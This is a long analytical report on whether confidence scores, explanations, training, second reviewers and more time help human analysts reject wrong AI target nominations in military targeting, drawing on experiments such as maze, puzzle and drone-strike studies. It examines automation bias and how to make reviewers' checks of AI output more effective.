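| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 43% | 21% | 0.6 |
| The same, with expressions of doubt on wrong moves only | 64% | 26% | 1.0 |
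| The same, with expressions of doubt where the AI's own probabilities were spread out | 50% | 40% | 0.3 |
| The usual message plus a view of the board | 70% | 35% | 0.9 |

With the usual message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. Adding expressions of doubt to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones helped a great deal, without making people much more suspicious of right moves. But the researchers could place them this accurately only because they knew which moves were right.

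The fourth row is the version that a developer could actually build. The researchers used the AI's own estimates of how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added the doubtful sentence when those estimates were spread over many pieces. About 69% of these sentences were attached to wrong moves, in a set where 64% of the moves were wrong, so they were barely better than sentences placed at random. People still acted on them, stepping in slightly more often on wrong moves than people who saw only the description, and nearly twice as often on right ones. They were therefore worse at telling wrong moves from right ones. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign of an improvement.

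Displaying the AI's internal probabilities would have been even worse. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave its chosen pieces an average probability of 97% but was right 53% of the time. Temperature scaling with a constant of 16.5 lowered the average to 53% but did not make the scores better at separating right moves from wrong ones. The probabilities the model stated when asked were about as well calibrated and only slightly better at making that distinction. Newer models in the study, including GPT-5.5, had the same basic weakness.

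Accounts conflict on the results of an earlier experiment with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), such phrases made people less likely to over-rely on wrong answers, depending on how the doubt was worded. Poelitz and colleagues say the hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. Without such phrases, people generally overestimate how accurate a language model's answers are, according to research led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers (UC Irvine, 2025).

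### Why a score cannot catch a confident error

Suppose a well-calibrated detector makes 1,000 nominations. It scores 800 of them at 0.95, and 40 of those are wrong. It scores the other 200 at 0.70, and 60 of those are wrong. A reviewer who checks all 200 low-scoring nominations and finds every error there has used the score as well as anyone can, but still approves 40 wrong targets, as many as Reviewer B approved with no score.

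The 40 invalid nominations have the same 0.95 score as the 760 valid ones, so the reviewer can't use the score to tell them apart. Anyone who rejected a nomination because it was marked 0.95 would be wrong 19 times out of 20. Better calibration wouldn't help, because 0.95 is already the correct figure for the group.

Look-alikes are especially likely to produce errors of this kind. When Poelitz and colleagues filled the puzzle board with pieces that resembled the right one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the model's stated uncertainty hardly changed. The model usually kept a high probability on a single piece, often a look-alike, instead of dividing it among the similar pieces. A seed drill with the outline of a rocket launcher poses the same problem for a detector, as does a decoy an enemy has built to fool it.

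To catch such an error, the reviewer needs evidence from somewhere else. The puzzle experiment gives some idea of how much this can help. Showing people the board, without any information about confidence, raised the share of wrong moves on which they stepped in from 22% to 70%. For the seed drill, the equivalent might be a map that marks the dealer's yard or a second image from another angle.

The reviewer must then be willing to set that evidence against a high score, and may be less willing once the score is on the screen. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who were surer of their own answer were less likely to drop it for a conflicting AI answer, with each extra point on the confidence scale cutting the odds by about 42%. But in *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people's self-confidence drifted towards the confidence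 the AI displayed. Together these results suggest that a displayed 0.95 could make an analyst less likely to correct a mistake by changing how sure the analyst feels about the yard, though neither experiment tested that whole sequence.

User surveys could also make a confidence display look less useful than it is. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), planners felt less confident in their decisions when they saw a forecast's uncertainty, but their confidence was not significantly related to how well they performed.

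### From online workers to trained analysts

Most of these participants were online workers or other members of the public, doing tasks they had never seen before. Trained analysts differ from them in ways that could make confidence displays either more or less useful.

Expertise should make confidence scores more useful. Zhang and colleagues expected scores to improve decisions where the person and the machine make different mistakes, and an analyst who has spent years looking at vehicles in a region will surely catch some errors that a detector misses. A low score would then direct attention to cases where the analyst's knowledge can help.

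Military personnel may also respond to advice differently from civilians. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Everyone identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. Kahn and colleagues think military education and familiarity with AI may explain this, but acknowledge that their design can't prove it. The cadets were also volunteers completing a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, in conditions very different from real targeting work. *Leading the Convoy*, which used a simulated convoy, also found that a military sample saw the situation differently from civilians and made different decisions.

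Neither comparison tested a confidence score for each nomination. The public sample in the cadet study came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which described some algorithms as high-confidence and others as low-confidence. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports that even the respondents who had done best during practice changed their answers only slightly more often for a high-confidence algorithm (about 20% of the time) than for a low-confidence one (16%).

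Training doesn't guarantee good judgement under pressure. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew rejected that output and shot the airliner down.

The rarity of errors may matter more than who the reviewers are. The AI was wrong on 30% of the city photographs, half of the logic puzzles and 64% of the puzzle moves, so participants had frequent reminders to be careful. A detector that is wrong one time in ten would give an analyst far fewer. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Rare errors also slow learning. The participants who learned to correct an overconfident AI saw about 25 wrong answers in 50 trials. An analyst would have to review about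 250 nominations, and find out whether each was correct, to learn from as many errors.

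## Whether explanations help people reject wrong recommendations

Because an explanation adds details about a particular nomination, it might expose high-confidence errors that a confidence score can't. The American directive on autonomy in weapons and the British JSP 936 both call for some kind of explainability, but neither specifies what an explanation should contain. This matters because, in experiments, some explanations helped people catch the machine's mistakes, while others made the mistakes more convincing.

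### Four kinds of explanation

When a detector labels a seed drill as a rocket launcher, the software could explain the label in several ways:

| What the reviewer can do | What the screen might show |
|---|---|
| See which input mattered | A heat map that glows over the machine's long frame |
| Compare with similar cases | The three training images most like this one, all of launchers |
| Read a stated reason | "Wheeled chassis with parallel tubes, consistent with a rocket launcher" |
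| Check a claim against its source | "No civilian business at this site", with a link to the land records |

The heat map, the training images and the stated reason all show how the seed drill resembles a launcher. That resemblance caused the detector's error, so studying these explanations may make the label easier to believe. An observant analyst might still notice that every training image shows a desert. The claim about the site is more useful because the analyst can open the record, find the machinery dealer and see that the claim is false.

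### Explanations that increased agreement

Many early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help about 75%. In a study like that, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they do so without judging the answers for themselves.

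Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer, and for the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

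Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the confidence score and 88% when they also saw highlights.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Each beer review had only two possible labels, so lower accuracy when the AI was wrong means that people rejected fewer of its wrong labels. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

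The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one of them, people who saw the highlights did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on this task were obvious to people, who then learned to discount its advice. They proposed this after seeing the results, so it is tentative. If they are right, explanations do the least harm when people would have caught the mistake anyway, which they would not if a seed drill looked like a launcher.

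The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for both labels when the AI's confidence was below a threshold. The AI made eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews. Seven were below the threshold, and the eighth had high confidence and highlighted evidence for only one label. People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but their final accuracy was not significantly better.

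People liked the explanations more than the results justified, so a tester who relied on a survey would have chosen them. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the best version of the explanations, with highlights chosen by a person, said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

### Explanations that made checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) got the opposite result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* by choosing a task in which people could check the answer. Across five experiments, 731 people looked for the true exit of a maze with four possible exits. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a line from the start to the recommended exit. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

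In the smallest mazes (ten squares by ten), the line didn't change how often people accepted a wrong exit, because they could easily solve the maze themselves. It made no clear difference in the medium mazes either. In the largest mazes (fifty by fifty), people who saw the line accepted wrong exits less often. They were also more accurate overall, which suggests they hadn't simply become suspicious of every recommendation.

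The explanation's format mattered as much as its content. People who got the same path as a list of words, such as "left, up, right", accepted wrong exits about as often as people who got no explanation. Another version turned the line blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit, though with so few people the true rate could be several per cent.

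Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of being wrong. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, many people accept the answer without checking. Consistent with this, people accepted fewer wrong maze exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. This is somewhat encouraging for target review, where far more is at stake, but when an analyst has hundreds of nominations to review, each check leaves less time for the rest.

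Wrong recommendations are also unusually easy to spot in a maze, because anyone can recognise a wall and every wrong recommendation came with a blue line that crossed one. A wrong nomination may have no visible flaw. A developer could not easily copy the blue line either, since software that could detect where its path crossed a wall would not have recommended that exit.

### The verifiability argument

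*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. This theory could account for both sets of results.

Their model comes from computer science, where some problems are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, it can take a very long time to find a way of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each link once. Similarly, when the machine draws a line through a maze, it does the slow search and the person only has to check the line, which is quick.

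Highlighting the text behind an AI's answer can help people check some answers but not others. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review in which the AI highlights praise for the special effects, although the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The reader has to read the whole review to find the mistake. But if the question is where Albert Einstein was born, one highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia settles it.

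Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier comparisons by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether the person and AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five cases where people could verify the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, a recommendation with a confidence score had also worked without an explanation.

This perfect split is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld made their own judgments about which explanations allowed verification after the studies' results were public, and they counted studies without weighting them by size. They also measured whether the person and machine together outperformed either alone, not whether people correctly rejected wrong recommendations. A reviewer could catch many more errors with an explanation and still be less accurate overall than the machine.

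The theory fits the results for the largest mazes well. The results for the written directions are harder to explain, because the directions also allowed a complete check but did not help. Fok and Weld can answer that verification is a matter of degree and that an explanation must make it easy enough. That is reasonable, but it could let people dismiss any failed explanation as too hard to check. A tester can avoid this by measuring before the trial how long the check takes.

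The theory also fits Bansal and colleagues' results on beer reviews and logic questions, where the explanations gave people no quick way to verify an answer. It doesn't predict the improvement on book reviews, which probably came from people's own ability to recognise the AI's mistakes.

An explanation may help a reviewer spot a wrong answer even if it can't verify a right one. Fok and Weld mention a lung-cancer model that justifies its diagnosis by highlighting something outside the lung. The equivalent for the detector would be a heat map that highlights a shed behind the vehicle. Fok and Weld think such obvious errors are rare, because a model can easily be wrong for a plausible reason. A model can also be right for a bad reason, and a reviewer who trusts the heat map will then reject a valid target.

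Even a good check may show that an explanation fails without showing that the recommendation is wrong. If a suggested path through a maze crosses a wall, that path fails, but another might reach the same exit. Similarly, finding a machinery dealer at the site removes one reason to believe the nomination, but an enemy could hide a real launcher among the seed drills. The analyst should then hold the nomination and look for more evidence.

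Fok and Weld also object to calling it over-reliance whenever someone accepts advice that turns out to be wrong. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, it is sensible for the person, when unsure, to accept the AI's answer, even on the rare occasion it is wrong. They prefer to judge whether the person's strategy was sound. This is a fair point about blaming an individual analyst, but a commander choosing between two displays still needs to know how many wrong targets analysts would accept with each.

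### Operators choosing between an agent's plans

Military researchers have studied explanations under the name "agent transparency", where the agent is software that proposes a course of action. The US Army Research Laboratory divided the information shown to the operator into three levels: the agent's plan, the reasoning behind it, and the predicted outcomes with their uncertainty.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the levels on people directing several unmanned vehicles. Participants completed eight missions at each level, and for each mission the agent offered a preferred plan and a backup. In three of the eight, outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, made the preferred plan wrong.

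*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research organisation, gives the results for right and wrong plans separately. The d′ values are derived from the group averages.

| What operators saw | Wrong plans rejected | Right plans accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 55% | 76% | 0.8 |
| The plan and the agent's reasons | 67% | 87% | 1.6 |
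| The plan, reasons and uncertainty | 81% | 89% | 2.1 |

These are some of the best results for explanations in a military setting. Giving operators reasons made them more likely to accept right plans and to reject wrong ones, whereas Bansal and colleagues' explanations mostly just made people more likely to agree. Adding uncertainty information raised correct rejections by another 14 percentage points and barely changed how often operators accepted right plans.

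The operators had two advantages that probably explain much of the difference. The information behind the agent's reasons was always accurate, even when its plan was wrong. Operators also received messages with intelligence and vehicle updates, so they could compare the agent's reasoning with facts it had not taken into account. The agent stated its uncertainty in specific terms, for example that the effect of fog on speed was unknown. An operator can tell what to check from a statement like this, but not from a score of 0.87.

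Each person saw only three wrong plans at each level, and the agent was wrong much more often than a detector that errs one time in ten. It is also unclear how much of the last improvement came from showing uncertainty, because *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), an Army Research Laboratory report, describes the top level as including predicted outcomes too.

Barnes and colleagues report a follow-up study that compared showing people reasons alone, reasons with predictions, and reasons with both predictions and uncertainty. Showing uncertainty improved performance overall, most clearly in correct rejections. Bhaskara cautions that the early account of this study did not give the statistics needed to judge whether the differences in accepting right plans were significant.

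Operators may not appreciate being shown a system's uncertainty, even though this is the feature that helps them most. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017) found in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* that showing uncertainty could make a system seem less usable and less trustworthy. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that showing uncertainty did not further increase trust.

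Adding detail to an explanation can also cancel its benefit. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Julia Wright and colleagues in which an agent suggested new routes for a convoy. When the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, operators accepted fewer wrong suggestions. When it also gave the time of the report, the improvement disappeared. Operators seem to have found the time ambiguous, perhaps because they couldn't tell whether an hour-old fog report was still accurate. Showing analysts the age of an image could cause the same problem, so the date may need a note on how quickly that kind of target moves.

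The effects of transparency on decision time and workload vary between studies. Neither rose in the study by Mercado and colleagues or in Wright's convoy experiment, but in an earlier route-planning experiment people who saw more information took longer at each checkpoint. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) summarises a 2014 study by Tove Helldin that is closer to target nomination. People classified targets with no help, with the software's proposed answer, or with the answer and the reasoning behind it. Performance improved with more transparency, but decisions took longer and workload rose. The summary does not report results separately for right and wrong proposals, so the improvement may have come partly from people accepting more of the right ones.

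Chan also cites a surveillance experiment in which showing the context behind the software's decision improved performance only when workload was high. This resembles the maze result, in which explanations helped only when the task was hard. But a busy reviewer also has less time to read explanations, and Bhaskara noted in 2017 that researchers still needed to test whether time pressure weakens the benefits of transparency.

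### Reasons written by language models

The experiments on reviews, mazes and vehicles predate today's language models, which can write a fluent reason for almost any recommendation. In 2020, Bansal and colleagues could find no automated way to write reasonable explanations for their logic questions, so one of them wrote the explanations by hand. This person condensed a test-preparation book's explanations for the right answers and made up supporting arguments for the wrong ones, in the same tone and of similar length.

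A current language model asked to justify a wrong answer would do much the same. The handmade arguments made people worse at rejecting the AI's mistakes, and there is little reason to expect better from a machine's more fluent ones. In target review, a paragraph on the seed drill's wheels, tubes and position near a road could make a weak nomination seem carefully reasoned.

The stated reason may also have nothing to do with how the software reached its answer. If a detector chooses the label and a separate language model explains it, the language model may receive only the label and the image. It will then describe what launchers look like, regardless of what the detector responded to. Even when one model produces both the answer and the reason, the reason is generated text that is not guaranteed to describe the calculation behind the answer.

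Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards, and the justification is still useful if others can check it. Similarly, a reason that a model invents after the fact could help an analyst if it came with a link to the land records, whereas a list of the model's numerical weights would be useless to the analyst despite being perfectly faithful.

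This argument works for the analyst, but engineers and investigators need to know what the detector responds to. An engineer needs this to predict where it will fail next, and an investigator needs it to work out after a strike why the software selected the seed drill. A logged reason that doesn't reflect how the software reached its result would mislead both.

Work from 2026 supports the distinction between persuading people and giving them something to check. In Benk and Miller's experiment with word puzzles, the group that got an explanation lowered its standard of evidence the most. That group also got cues about uncertainty, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation or the cues had this effect.

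In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, a precise text description of the piece the AI had chosen made people step in about twice as often on wrong moves and no more often on right ones. People could compare the description with the finished pattern in front of them, and it did not argue that the move was correct.

Targeting software could similarly describe a possible target in enough detail for the analyst to disagree, such as "six-wheeled truck with a raised launcher, facing north, absent from yesterday's image". An analyst who counts two wheels, or finds the same object in yesterday's image, has a good reason to reject the nomination.

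Letting people question the model may also help. In the studies Fok and Weld reviewed, a single written rationale did not help people answer questions about long documents, but interactive explanations helped in two studies. Conversation takes time, though, and Fok and Weld warn that it can reinforce people's biases. An analyst who asks a language model what is at an address also needs to see the record, because the model could be wrong.

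### What a requirement would have to name

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out what users should be able to learn from an explanation. It conceived its explainable-AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues in *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, describe the goal as AI that users could understand and "appropriately" trust. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017), the programme's manager, listed questions a user might ask, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?"

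Those questions are more useful to someone writing requirements than the word "explainable", which the Department of Defense added to its directive on autonomy in weapons two years after the programme ended. They also need different answers. A heat map is an attempt to answer "Why did you do that?" Answering "When do you fail?" requires test results, such as error rates of 4% in the desert and 34% on farmland. A contractor who has to provide "an explanation" can choose to answer whichever question is easier.

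The best-supported kind of explanation is a specific claim that the reviewer can check against its source much faster than they could do a full assessment. The check must also give different results for right and wrong nominations.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and that the software makes two claims about every nomination. The first is that long parallel tubes are visible in the image. The analyst finds this false for 10 of the wrong nominations and, because some images are blurred, for 45 of the 900 valid ones. The second is that there is no civilian business at the site. Land records contradict this for 60 of the wrong nominations and 45 of the valid ones.

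An analyst who rejected every nomination that failed the check on tubes would lose 45 valid targets and catch 10 errors, a d′ of about 0.4. Using the land records instead would lose the same number of valid targets but catch 60 errors, a d′ of about 1.9. These figures are invented, but the reason for the difference applies generally. Looking for tubes repeats what the detector already did, so the analyst will tend to make the same mistake, whereas the land records contain information the detector never had.

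Policy could therefore require each nomination to list the main claims it depends on, link each claim to the image or record behind it, and include at least one source independent of the detector. If no independent source exists, the screen should show that, which would warn the reviewer. This rule would be harder to meet than a requirement for heat maps, because someone would have to connect the databases and keep them current, and some analysts may lack clearance for the source behind a claim.

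The rule would still need a trial with analysts, since most of the evidence comes from mazes, puzzles and simulated missions. The trial should include some wrong nominations with persuasive explanations and no obvious flaw. If every wrong nomination came with an explanation as visibly mistaken as a maze route drawn through a wall, the explanations would look far more effective than they would be in use.

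## Training, time and the order of judgement

A reviewer's decision depends on what the screen shows, but also on whether they formed a view before seeing the machine's answer, what they have learned from practice to expect, who else checks the nomination and how much time they have. Commanders can change most of these other factors without buying new software.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

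Doctors and pilots have long used routines that interrupt a quick judgement, such as checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Researchers call these *cognitive forcing functions*, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing.

Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to make meals healthier, most of them with advice from a simulated AI. Some people saw the advice and an explanation straight away. Others had to decide first and could then change their answer, had to wait for the advice, or had to ask for it. People in these last three groups relied on wrong advice significantly less than those who saw the advice and explanation straight away. The main comparison pools the three designs,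 so it is better evidence for making people think first than for any one way of doing it.

People tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Too much friction can also raise mental workload and make people perform worse, according to the study of AI-assisted writing.

A target-review screen could mark where an object is, hide the label, prompt the analyst to identify it, and then reveal "rocket launcher". The analyst would still have the machine's help in finding objects, but would know that the software marks only objects it classifies as military, which is a large hint. Mixing in some objects that the detector did not nominate would weaken the hint, but would give the analyst more objects to review.

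Working with the detector on earlier shifts may also influence an analyst's first judgement. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and extended the bias to ambiguous images. Someone who has spent a year approving the detector's labels may mistake a seed drill for a launcher even when there is no label on the screen.

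### When a machine disagreed at random

Judging first doesn't ensure that people stick to a correct judgement. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments on simulated drone strikes in which everyone judged first. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

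| | Experiment 1 (135 people) | Experiment 2 (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right after a disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions on firing reversed after a disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In the second experiment, people whom the robot contradicted gave final answers that were less accurate than a coin toss. Those who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement carried no information. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answers in 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that gave its view in a text box, and in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid.

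Changing one's answer was not necessarily foolish. Suppose someone is right 72% of the time and believes the robot is right 85% of the time, with independent mistakes. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the robot is:

(0.85 × 0.28) ÷ (0.85 × 0.28 + 0.15 × 0.72) ≈ 0.69

Anyone with that belief should switch. But this robot was right only half the time, so the true figure is 28%. It had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they got no feedback showing how many it made. In the second experiment, participants rated it as more capable at the task than themselves.

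Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble military threat detection. Participants could rely only on their memory of a symbol, whereas an analyst can look at the image again. No group heard the robot's view first, so the experiments can't show whether judging first helped. They do show that people can still over-rely heavily on the robot after making their own judgement.

### A little knowledge of AI, and a lot

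Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task with evidence that people could check. Their 9,000 participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from each aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly, before getting any advice.

How often people changed their answers depended on their AI background, which Horowitz and Kahn define as an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer after an algorithm's advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people in the middle and 16% for those with the most.

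A short AI awareness course might therefore move a wary novice to the point on the curve where people defer most. However, the curve is based on comparing different people, not on tracking anyone through training. It also counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. There is little data at its upper end, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

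The later comparison of West Point cadets with civilians used the same task but separated right advice from wrong. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all the trials analysed, against 9.0% for civilians. Those figures are low partly because the advice was right in many of the trials. When the advice was wrong, the modelled probability of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

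Cadets rejected correct advice about as often as civilians did (in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials), so they seem to have been more discerning and not just more stubborn. They were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right against the civilians' 52%, but a gap remained after the model adjusted for this. Cadets changed their answers more often when the aid was described as extensively tested than when it was described as still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while the civilians' rates barely differed.

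A reviewer who doubts AI's moral judgement may still trust it too readily on intelligence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, participants often doubted that a machine could understand morality. One described it as "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". Someone with this attitude might readily accept an AI's label on a truck, because the label is intelligence.

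### Practice on failures, and feedback

People may learn more from seeing a system fail than from being told that it can. In 2008 the psychologist Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid give some wrong diagnoses during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. The people who followed a false diagnosis tended to be those who had checked least. The sample was very small, but the training required few resources.

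Training about automation bias itself has also had some success. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that it reduced how often people followed wrong automated instructions, but not how often they overlooked a problem when the automation raised no alarm. An analyst faces both situations, and the second occurs whenever the software fails to flag that a building is a school.

Trainers can use a system's test results to design practice sessions. In early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Current models are surely better, but each will have conditions that make it less accurate. For the detector trained on deserts, analysts could practise on a mix of seed drills and real launchers on farmland,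 and find out after each decision which it was. Without the real launchers, they would learn to reject everything on a farm.

A targeting cell can give analysts immediate feedback, as in Li and Steyvers's experiment, by using old images whose contents are known. Feedback from operations is slow and one-sided, because an investigation may reveal that an approved target was a tractor, but nobody investigates a launcher that an analyst wrongly rejected. Analysts who heard only about wrong approvals would probably become more cautious without getting better at telling tractors from launchers.

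### Rare errors and planted ones

People miss things more often when those things are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for particular objects. People missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. In later experiments, Wolfe's group traced the effect to people needing more evidence before they reported a rare object. They could still distinguish images that contained an object from those that didn't just as well.

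So a detector may become harder to supervise as it improves. Reviewer B, who rejects 60% of wrong nominations and 6% of valid ones when one in ten is wrong, behaves like someone who thinks approving a wrong target is about 2.8 times as bad as losing a valid one. If the error rate falls to one in a hundred and B keeps the same skill and the same priorities, signal detection theory implies a much more permissive line:

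| Per 1,000 nominations | One in ten wrong | One in a hundred wrong, line moves | One in a hundred wrong, line stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong nominations rejected | 60 | about 1 | 6 |
| Valid nominations rejected | 54 | about 2 | about 59 |

When the line moves, B catches only 14% of the errors. B is applying the same priorities to a better detector, so "carelessness" seems the wrong word for this. Keeping the line where it was would catch four or five more wrong targets but lose 57 more valid ones, which makes sense only if a wrong approval is at least 12 times as bad as a lost target. Many people would accept that ratio where a wrong approval could kill a family and a rejected nomination can be reviewed again.

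Planting errors is one way to keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare. Airport security software inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and afterwards identifies them to the screener. A targeting cell whose 1,000 nominations include 10 wrong ones could add 100 planted errors, which would give reviewers 10% more to review but make one nomination in ten wrong again. The cell would also have enough wrong nominations to measure how many its reviewers catch. The sample-size calculation for testing two screens put the number needed at about 95 per screen.

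Planting errors mostly makes reviewers stricter. It makes them better at telling errors from correct outputs only if they find out what they missed and learn from it. It is also dangerous in live targeting, because a planted target could reach a strike list if the software fails to remove it.

Wolfe's group found a method that would avoid this danger. After short sessions with frequent targets and full feedback, people kept a good threshold for reporting a target through later periods when targets were rare and they got no feedback. Analysts could do such a session on a separate system at the start of a shift.

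### A second reviewer

Suppose two people with Reviewer A's abilities must both approve a nomination, and their mistakes are independent. Each approves 70% of wrong nominations, so both approve 49%. Together they reject 5.9% of valid nominations, up from 3% for A alone. Their joint d′ is about 1.59, against 1.36 for A alone, so the pair is somewhat better at telling valid nominations from wrong ones, as well as more cautious.

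Assuming that two reviewers err independently is optimistic when both look at the same picture. If 50 of the 100 wrong nominations look exactly like launchers, neither person will catch those from the image. A's 30 correct rejections therefore all come from the other 50. A second reviewer of equal ability would catch 12 of the 20 of these that A missed, leaving 58 wrong approvals.

Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews followed wrong automated instructions as often as people working alone. Crew members share a task and may each count on the other to check, so this was not a test of two separate reviews. Still, it suggests that the second reviewer should not know what the first decided. Giving the reviewers different evidence, such as land records, would help with the look-alikes.

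Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that traditional target planning involves numerous planners with a wide range of expertise, who act as built-in checks and balances. When some 20 people using Maven do work that once took more than 2,000, many of the people who might have objected are no longer involved.

### The pressure of time

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Oliverio reported that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. The commission's page for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups and research institutes, but no Pentagon official who could explain how much time reviewers get.

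The pace of the Iran war shows why the witnesses were worried. In a sworn declaration from June, the Pentagon's AI chief said that a version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to send more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to Just Security. That is an average of one target every 173 seconds. Reviewers may have had longer than that for each target, since ten people working at once would have had almost half an hour, and staff may have prepared many of the targets before the war. But each target should pass through several kinds of review, which would leave less time for each. The Pentagon could resolve the uncertainty by publishing how long reviewers spent.

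Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, argues that compressed decision times turn supervision into "rubber-stamping". The experimental evidence is less clear. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which allowed less time but also hid more of the aircraft. In 2024 Emely Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. In 7% of cases, wrong advice led the experts to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. Extra time would help most if reviewers spent it on new evidence, such as the land records.

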